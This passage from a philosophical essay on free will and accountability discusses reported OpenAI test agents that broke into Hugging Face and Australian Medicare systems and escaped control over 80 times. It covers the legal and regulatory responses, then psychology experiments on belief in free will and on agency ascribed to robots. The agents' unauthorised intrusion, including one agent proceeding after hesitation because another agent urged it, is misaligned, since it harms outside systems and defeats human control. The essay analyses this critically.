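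The agents' written reasoning bears on List's further requirement of moral thought. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, paused, and went ahead after another agent told it to. Others called the activity unethical and refused to take part. This is some evidence that moral considerations can affect what such agents do, though their written reasoning may not show what causes their actions. It is hard to judge from this what each agent deserves, because one research model drove most of the activity, and agents that refused may have run on the same weights as agents that took part. OpenAI quarantined those weights, which is close to what free-will sceptics recommend for dangerous people, and it could do so without deciding whether any agent was guilty.

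If an employee had broken into Hugging Face to do well on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable whether or not it had been negligent. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil explains that this rule doesn't cover AI systems, because they are neither employees nor legal persons, so anyone who sues has to show that OpenAI or its staff were negligent. Weil thought this might be difficult, but he was writing in July, before OpenAI published the list of signals it had missed. He would prefer strict liability, which already applies to people who keep wild animals.

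Weil also considers what would happen if the law did give AI systems duties of their own. A nightclub has to pay when its bouncer is too rough at the door, but not when he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Similarly, OpenAI would probably be liable if its agents used illegal means to reach the goal it had set them, but probably not if they pursued a goal they had picked up unintentionally in training. So treating machines as responsible agents could let their makers escape liability when the machines had gone most badly wrong.

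Australia's parliament was the first to question OpenAI in person about a breach of its own government's systems. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and apologised, saying, "We should have handled our responsibilities better."

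Kwon called the breach accidental and took responsibility chiefly for how the company had handled it. He was answering because of his position, and nobody suggested that he had chosen to enter the Medicare site. This kind of accountability depends on somebody knowing what happened. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of such incidents.

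On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that the government plans to require companies to report such breaches and to create a regulator that can impose large penalties, and that the legislation should reach Parliament next year. The review, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), only asked the government to "consider" mandatory reporting.

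Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the breach violated no existing Australian law and that the federal police had opened no investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government is now considering an offence of "failure to prevent". Britain already has one for bribery: a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. But the bribe-payer is a person with a guilty mind. For AI systems, lawmakers would have to define the forbidden result without relying on anyone's intention, or explain what it means for a machine to intend a result.

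In the United States, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports the group's argument that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The group alleges that the agents knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and that employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. The suit ascribes knowledge to both the machines and the people, but it asks the court to restrain only the company. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

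A coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded answers from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the incident as a failure to test and deploy the technology responsibly. Florida had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on 1 June, before the break-in. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence and strict liability among the suit's ten counts. The Florida Attorney General wants the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

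Some critics think that calling agents "rogue" helps the company. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026) that a model's outputs reflect no intent or agency of its own and result from human decisions. They want investigators to start with what managers decided and when. That is good practical advice, but it doesn't depend on denying that models have agency. Managers can be at fault for their decisions even if the model also made choices, just as a zookeeper who leaves a cage open is at fault even if the tiger chooses which way to run.

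California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar argument when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it said, OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blames the company's culture. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

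International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* sets out California's claims of unfair competition and public nuisance. The state wants court orders, any profits gained through misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The article also reports that OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on any of this. If the judge accepts the figure of more than 80, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen another escape, even if nobody could have predicted that the agents would go to Hugging Face.

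## What belief in free will does for social ideals

When a court asks what OpenAI's managers decided, it assumes they had other options. Historians, economists and voters assume the same when they explain or judge what people do. This assumption may not require free will in any strong sense. Still, many people fear that society would get worse if people stopped believing in free will, and psychologists have tried to test whether it would.

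### Agency and structure

Sociologists have long disagreed about how far people's choices explain what happens in a society. They use "structure" to mean the lasting arrangements that limit people's options, such as class, law and custom, and "agency" to mean people's capacity to choose and act independently. If a miner's son becomes a miner, a sociologist who stresses structure will point out that the mine was the only employer in the valley, while one who stresses agency will point out that the son's brother left for the city.

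The British sociologist Anthony Giddens argued that people need social structures to act at all, and that these structures last only because people keep acting in line with them. Language is a common example. A speaker can say something new only by using grammar she didn't invent. By speaking, she helps keep that grammar in use, or helps change it if she breaks a rule and enough other people do the same.

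The dispute over structure and agency is separate from the one about determinism. The single employer made mining likely for both brothers, but it didn't settle what either would do. Determinism, if true, applies as much to the brother who left as to the one who stayed. A sociologist can therefore give structure great weight and believe in libertarian free will, or give agency great weight and be a hard determinist.

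List thinks the social sciences support free will because they explain people as agents who choose. In *Free Will Is Real*, he tells Horgan that agency is like the institutions economists study, which depend on physical facts but which nobody could explain by listing molecules.

His own research with the political scientists James Fishkin and Robert Luskin is a good example. They studied what happens when groups of citizens discuss an issue. Discussion could give the citizens a shared understanding of what they disagreed about, even though it didn't make them agree. To explain this, we have to say that people listened to reasons and came to see their options differently, but not that determinism is false. The social sciences clearly presuppose that people choose, but a compatibilist can accept everything these sciences presuppose.

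Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is a status people ascribe to one another in social life, not a property an individual has, and that this status brings accountability. They checked six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research against a list of features from linguistic anthropology. All six mentioned an agent's control over its actions, but only one mentioned obligations to others, and none mentioned that others might evaluate those actions.

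Accountability is partly a status that other people confer, but they can confer it wrongly. In 1386 a court at Falaise in Normandy had a sow hanged for killing a child, though the trial did not make the sow able to answer for the death. We can criticise that court only if accountability also depends on what the accused can understand and do.

### Political freedom

"Freedom" can also mean something that a government gives or takes away. The remark by McCarthy that East Germany denied its citizens choices relies on his distinction between two aspects of free will. The external aspect is the set of results that a person P can achieve in a situation s:

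Poss(P, s) = {x | Can(P, x, s)}.

As in the cut-wire test, the set of options depends on P's position in the world, so a border wall shrinks the set for everyone behind it. The introspective aspect is what P knows about the set. A government that jams foreign broadcasts may hide some of its citizens' options without removing any.

Many laws work by threat, which leaves the forbidden act possible but changes its results. An East German could still try to climb the Berlin Wall, but she could no longer reach West Berlin without risking being shot. McCarthy's set contains results and not just movements, so it can represent the loss of that result too.

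A hard determinist can therefore campaign against the wall without contradicting herself. A dictator may sincerely believe that his subjects have libertarian free will and build a wall because he expects them to exercise that free will.

The separation is less clean when a government shapes what people want. Suppose a state brings up its children so that none of them ever wishes to leave. It could then open its border and give its citizens a large set of options, but many of us would still call them unfree. Our reason would be similar to the worry about Professor Plum, whose community trained him before he could resist. McCarthy's remark also doesn't help with ideals that involve desert, such as the belief that hard workers deserve more than idle ones, because he deliberately leaves credit and blame out of his account.

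### Reading that free will is an illusion

The best-known evidence that belief in free will matters comes from two experiments that Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler published in 2008. In the first, half of the 30 participants read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick that dismissed free will, and half read a passage of his about consciousness that didn't mention it. They then did 20 arithmetic problems on a computer. The experimenters told them that a glitch would make the answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to solve the problems honestly. Those who had read the passage against free will pressed the bar less often.

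The second experiment split 122 people into five groups. Some spent a minute on each of 15 statements against free will, others on statements in its favour or on neutral ones. They then answered 15 test questions for a dollar each, and a ruse let some groups pay themselves with no risk of being caught. The people who had read the statements against free will and could cheat took the most money.

In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues calculated the size of these effects using d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The effects on cheating were 0.88 and 0.84, remarkably large for a few minutes' reading.

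They then ran five studies of their own with similar materials and far more people. Participants in three of the studies took a 15-question test, saw the answers and reported their own scores.

| Study | People | What one group read against free will | Effect on belief in free will (d) | Average score claimed, that group | Average score claimed, neutral group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 | Statements, 30 seconds each | No reliable change | No test | No test |
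| 2 | 283 | Crick's passage | No reliable change | 9.52 | 10.34 |
| 3 | 268 | Crick's passage | No reliable change | 9.78 | 10.08 |
| 4 | 804 | Statements, a minute each | −0.13 | No test | No test |
| 5 | 982 | Statements | −0.15 | 9.88 | 10.11 |

None of the differences in claimed scores was statistically reliable, and all three were in the opposite direction from the original result. In the fifth study, the statements did weaken people's belief in free will a little, but those people claimed no more correct answers than the others.

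The replications have weaknesses. They took place online and offered a $10 bonus to each of the ten highest scorers, whereas Vohs and Schooler had paid for every answer. They also had no comparison group that couldn't cheat, so nobody knows how much cheating went on. If almost everyone reported honestly, there was little cheating for a change in belief to affect. But other laboratories had also failed to repeat the result, and by 2014 Vohs and Schooler accepted that the link was more elusive than they had thought.

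### What the pooled evidence shows

In *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, Genschow, Cracco, Schooler and colleagues (2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. They found that texts meant to lower people's belief in free will do so, by about 0.29 on a scale much like Cohen's d, and raise belief in determinism by 0.17. The drop was 0.38 when researchers measured belief straight away and 0.21 when they measured it after another task, so the effect seems to fade within a single session.

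The effects on behaviour were less solid, because the small experiments found large effects and the large experiments found almost none. This pattern usually means that small studies with disappointing results have stayed in the drawer. One way to correct for it is to fit a line through the results:

effect = a + b × standard error.

The standard error measures how imprecise a study is, so a is the effect expected from a perfectly precise study. For antisocial behaviour, b was about 3, so a study with a standard error of 0.3 would tend to report an effect about 0.9 larger than a perfectly precise study would. Genschow and colleagues estimated a in two ways, and reported it as zero if the line gave an effect in the opposite direction.

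| What researchers measured | Experiments | Average effect | 95% interval | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial behaviour of all kinds | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 | 0 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | 0 |

The corrections in the last three rows rest on so few experiments that they could easily be wrong. For cheating, the average effect was 0.94 in the experiments that confirmed a change in belief and 0.02 in the others. This is what one might expect if the text has an effect only when it weakens people's belief, but three of the four results behind the higher figure came from Vohs and Schooler's own paper.

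Even a real effect would be hard to attribute to belief in free will, because the same texts lowered people's belief in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, at least as much. The drop in dualism could matter because *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will*, which repeats and extends a 2009 experiment by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, reports that belief in dualism is the better predictor of whether people help others.

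The evidence that belief in free will affects mental control is no stronger than the evidence that it affects morals. An earlier study found that people who had read a text against free will slowed down less after making a mistake. *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?* describes a replication in which the text changed people's beliefs about as much as before, but they still slowed down as usual. *Automatic or controlled* also reports no substantial effect on cognitive control.

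Reading a single text can shift what people say about free will, but there is no good evidence that it changes how they behave. The belief may still affect behavior. People who hear for years from teachers and friends that free will is an illusion may respond differently from people who read one page of Crick, and nobody has run an experiment to test this.

### Punishment, victims and public goods

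If belief in free will supports morality, it may also lead people to punish more harshly. In 2014 Azim Shariff and colleagues had some students read Crick's passage against free will. They then told all the students about a man who had beaten another man to death, and said that treatment would make him harmless, so that any further punishment would be retribution. The students who had read the passage recommended about five years in prison on average, and the others about ten.

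The pooled evidence on punishment doesn't confirm this. Genschow and colleagues also describe a study in which reading such texts changed professional judges' belief in free will but not their judgments. This result suggests that a magazine article is unlikely to make courts more lenient.

People who believe more strongly in free will tend to want more retribution, and several studies have repeated this finding. They also tend to see other people's acts as intended, think the world is just, and blame victims for their bad luck. The belief might cause these attitudes, but the reverse is equally possible, since someone who badly wants wrongdoers to suffer has a motive for thinking they could have done otherwise.

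Krishna Savani, Nicole Stephens and Hazel Markus (2011) instead changed whether people were thinking about choice. Some participants watched a video of a man doing ordinary things in a room and pressed a key whenever he made a choice, while others pressed it whenever he touched an object. Across the experiments, Americans who had been thinking about choice gave less support to policies that benefit society as a whole, such as reducing pollution, or promote equality, such as affirmative action. They gave more support to policies that extend individual rights, such as legalising drugs. They also blamed victims more and felt less empathy for disadvantaged people. Indian participants didn't lose empathy, so the effect probably depends on what choice means in a culture.

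These results bear on agency and structure, because someone who has just counted choices in a video may explain a man's poverty by his decisions and overlook the wages in his town. The meta-analysis isn't evidence against them, since counting choices needn't change anyone's opinion about free will. But the experiments rely on a brief prompt, as the cheating experiments did, and I would want them repeated with much larger groups before drawing lessons for public policy.

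### Whether to keep the belief

Saul Smilansky, an Israeli philosopher, thinks that people are mostly wrong about free will and that this is mostly good. He agrees with sceptics that nobody has the ultimate control that would make suffering truly deserved, but he thinks a decent society has to treat people as if their choices counted and, above all, must never punish the innocent. If everyone came to believe that the guilty deserve punishment no more than the innocent do, the rule against punishing the innocent might weaken. People might also take less pride in what they achieve and feel less remorse for what they do. Because the illusion is already widespread, he wants us to leave it alone rather than spread it through lies.

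The finding that people behave badly after reading that free will is an illusion has largely failed to hold up, which weakens the empirical case for preserving the illusion. A moral objection is that the illusion benefits some people and harms others. A citizen may enjoy feeling that she has earned her success, while a prisoner serves extra years because he is thought to deserve them, and nobody has told him that this reason is false.

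Smilansky can answer that reading one passage is very different from losing a belief held since childhood. If he is right about the danger, a society might discover it only after people had lost the belief, when it would be hard to restore. This is a fair reason for caution but a less persuasive reason for keeping quiet, since the same argument would justify keeping quiet about almost any old and comfortable error.

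Pereboom and Caruso think that we would be better off without the belief in basic desert. They base their alternative to retribution on quarantine:

1. A person who carries a deadly infection may have done nothing wrong, but we may still isolate her to protect others.
2. We may isolate a dangerous criminal for the same reason, even if he doesn't deserve to suffer.
3. We may not treat the carrier more harshly than safety requires, and we owe her care. The same holds for the criminal.
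4. A health service that only isolated the sick, and did nothing about dirty water, would be failing. A state should likewise deal with the causes of crime, such as poverty, abuse and untreated mental illness.

The last step is Caruso's main addition, and it would change social policy more than it would change prisons. Pereboom also thinks personal life would survive. A woman whose friend betrays her could feel sadness instead of resentment. She could still tell the friend he did wrong, ask him to change and end the friendship if he won't.

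Critics say the proposal permits too much, because a state could lock up people who seem dangerous but have done nothing. Caruso replies that a state must use the least restrictive means that will keep others safe, and that predictions of violence are too unreliable to justify detaining people who haven't hurt anyone. That answer works today, but it would weaken if the predictions improved.

Critics also say that the quarantine model permits too little. Smilansky argues that if criminals don't deserve hardship, the state must compensate them for losing their liberty by making prison as pleasant as a good hotel, which he calls "funishment". This would be very expensive and would hardly deter anyone, so crime would rise and the state would have to confine more and more people. Pereboom can reply that even comfortable confinement deters people, since few would give up their families and plans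 for a nice room. We also don't owe luxury to people we quarantine for an infection. But the model still has trouble with a man who murdered his only enemy and will never hurt anyone again. Pereboom can justify asking him to make amends and helping him reform, but not the long sentence that most people would demand.

Compatibilists think that both sides exaggerate what is at stake. Consent is their best example. A patient's consent to an operation is valid if she understands what the surgeon will do, can weigh it up and isn't under threat. Nobody asks whether her decision could have been predicted. Personal autonomy also needs only ordinary choice. We let adults run their own lives because they usually know what matters to them, because they learn by doing so, and because it is insulting to have someone else take over. Sceptics about free will can accept all of this, and most do.

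The ideal of autonomy also doesn't follow from choice alone. The company overrides its backup agent whenever it likes, and nobody objects, even if the agent chooses in McCarthy's sense. We respect a person partly because she has a life of her own that can go well or badly for her.

Merit divides compatibilists and sceptics more deeply. The claim "she merits the job" needs no theory of free will if it means she would do it best. Often it also means she deserves the higher pay because she worked for it. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people don't deserve their natural talents, and that even the character that enables them to make an effort depends largely on family and circumstances for which they can claim no credit. He still thought people are entitled to whatever they qualify for under fair rules. On this view, a runner who crosses the line first is entitled to the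 medal, whether or not she deserves her natural ability.

Other egalitarians want society to compensate people for bad luck but not for bad choices. G. A. Cohen defended a view of this kind and accepted that it forces political philosophers to deal with the free will problem. If a gambler's recklessness is itself bad luck, then on this view society has to compensate him too. A compatibilist can answer that the gambler understood the odds and had a fair chance to stop, and that this is all it means for the choice to be his own. That answer seems adequate to justify making gamblers bear their own small losses, but it is much harder to accept as a reason to let one starve.

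### What people believe about determinism

Smilansky's argument assumes that ordinary people believe in libertarian free will. If their idea of freedom is closer to the compatibilist one, there is less illusion to protect or give up.

In a 2006 study, Eddy Nahmias and colleagues asked people to imagine a supercomputer with complete information about the laws of nature and the state of the world. Before a man called Jeremy is born, the computer deduces from this information that he will rob a bank on a certain day, and he does. About three quarters of the participants said Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, and slightly more said he was to blame.

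In 2007 Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe got the opposite answer. They described a Universe A, in which past events completely cause everything that happens, including every decision. When they asked whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, 86% of participants said no. Other participants read about Bill, a man in Universe A who burns down his house, killing his wife and three children, so that he can be with his secretary. In this group, 72% said that Bill was fully responsible.

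Nichols and Knobe suggested that strong feelings about the murders may distort people's judgment. Dylan Murray and Nahmias later proposed instead that many people take "completely caused" to mean that a person's thoughts make no difference to what she does. Determinism doesn't imply this. That would be true of the backup agent only if the agent had the midnight timer. Murray and Nahmias found that most people who gave incompatibilist answers had misread determinism this way.

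Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues (2010) asked students in the United States, Hong Kong, India and Colombia whether anyone in a deterministic universe could be fully responsible for their actions, and in each place most said no. They didn't check whether the students had understood determinism, so the agreement may mean that students in all four places rejected determinism or that they mistook it for fate.

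On this evidence, common sense supports neither side. People seem to have no settled theory of free will, which counts against Smilansky's claim that society rests on one. They do have firm views about particular cases, where they care whether someone wanted to do what he did, meant to do it and was free from pressure.

### What people believe about robots

When a machine does the choosing, people start to ask whether it feels anything. In one of his 2015 studies, Joshua Shepherd described agents that behave identically, and told some participants that the agents were conscious and others that they weren't. Most participants ascribed free will to the agents described as conscious and denied it to the others. This directly challenges List, who told Horgan that he deliberately leaves consciousness out of his definition of agency, partly because he thinks companies are agents without it.

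The Sharif philosophers cited similar evidence from Nahmias, Corey Hill Allen and Bradley Loveall, who found that people link a robot's free will to its capacity for emotions such as guilt. But much of that evidence compares people's ratings with one another, so some participants may have judged the robot to be free and then assumed that it had feelings. Shepherd's study is better evidence that the belief in consciousness comes first, because he told participants which agents were conscious.

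In *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, Bello, Licato and Bringsjord try to base a design for robots on ordinary judgments of freedom. People call a choice free when the agent wanted and intended it and nothing constrained it. An act counts as intended only if the agent knows what he is doing while he does it. A man who means to phone his sister but dials his mother's number out of habit didn't phone his mother intentionally. They argue that a free robot therefore needs a kind of self-consciousness.

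They use a simulation to show what this would do. A robot has a duty to help a wounded comrade, but a hacker's virus makes it attack him whenever it intends to help. A robot without a model of itself sees its own arm strike, infers that it intended harm, and so ascribes to itself intentions both to help and to hurt. A robot that keeps track of which acts come from its own intentions can tell that the attack doesn't, and can stop itself.

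The simulation is a good argument for self-monitoring, but it doesn't show that the robot needs the consciousness that Shepherd's participants had in mind. A record of its own intentions might work just as well if the robot felt nothing. People who ask whether a robot is conscious probably want to know whether it has experiences, and they couldn't learn that from such a record.

### When people say that a machine chose

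Timaite and Castelle cite a 2024 experiment in which some people who had talked with ChatGPT regarded it as an agent and others didn't. They suggest that anyone who uses an AI agent ask whether they would blame or praise it, whether it is truly answerable for what it does, and whether they would give it a present and expect one in return. They expected most users in 2025 to find at least some of these questions absurd. They also warn of "agency washing", in which a company describes its product as an agent to shift blame onto it. Courts and lawmakers have so far resisted this. Timaite and Castelle want regulators to license AI agents for limited tasks, much as California has granted and withdrawn permission for self-driving cars.

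We can only guess how the habit of speaking this way will affect social ideals. It might make people less retributive. Someone who works all day with agents whose choices have causes she can look up may start to think of a burglar's choices in the same way. Greene and Cohen predicted that neuroscience would lead to such a change, but there is little sign of it so far. The experiments suggest that one more argument against free will wouldn't make people less retributive, but we can't infer from them what thirty years of working with machines would do.

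People might instead treat "the agent chose" as a figure of speech, as they do when they say that a lift has decided not to come. The studies of robots make this seem likely as long as people think machines feel nothing. If a chatbot's friendlier manner persuaded users that it had feelings, they would probably ascribe free will to it, even though it made decisions in the same way as before. Its manufacturer could therefore influence whether the public thinks it has free will by adjusting its tone.

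If thinking about choice makes people overlook circumstances, as Savani's work suggests, a report that "the agent chose to delete the backup" may lead readers to overlook the full disk, the missing approval step and the manager who removed that step to save time. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same account, one with the word "chose" and one with "the program selected", and asking both what the company should change. If the first group proposed replacing the agent and the second proposed restoring the approval step, the verb would matter for safety whether or not the agent had free will.
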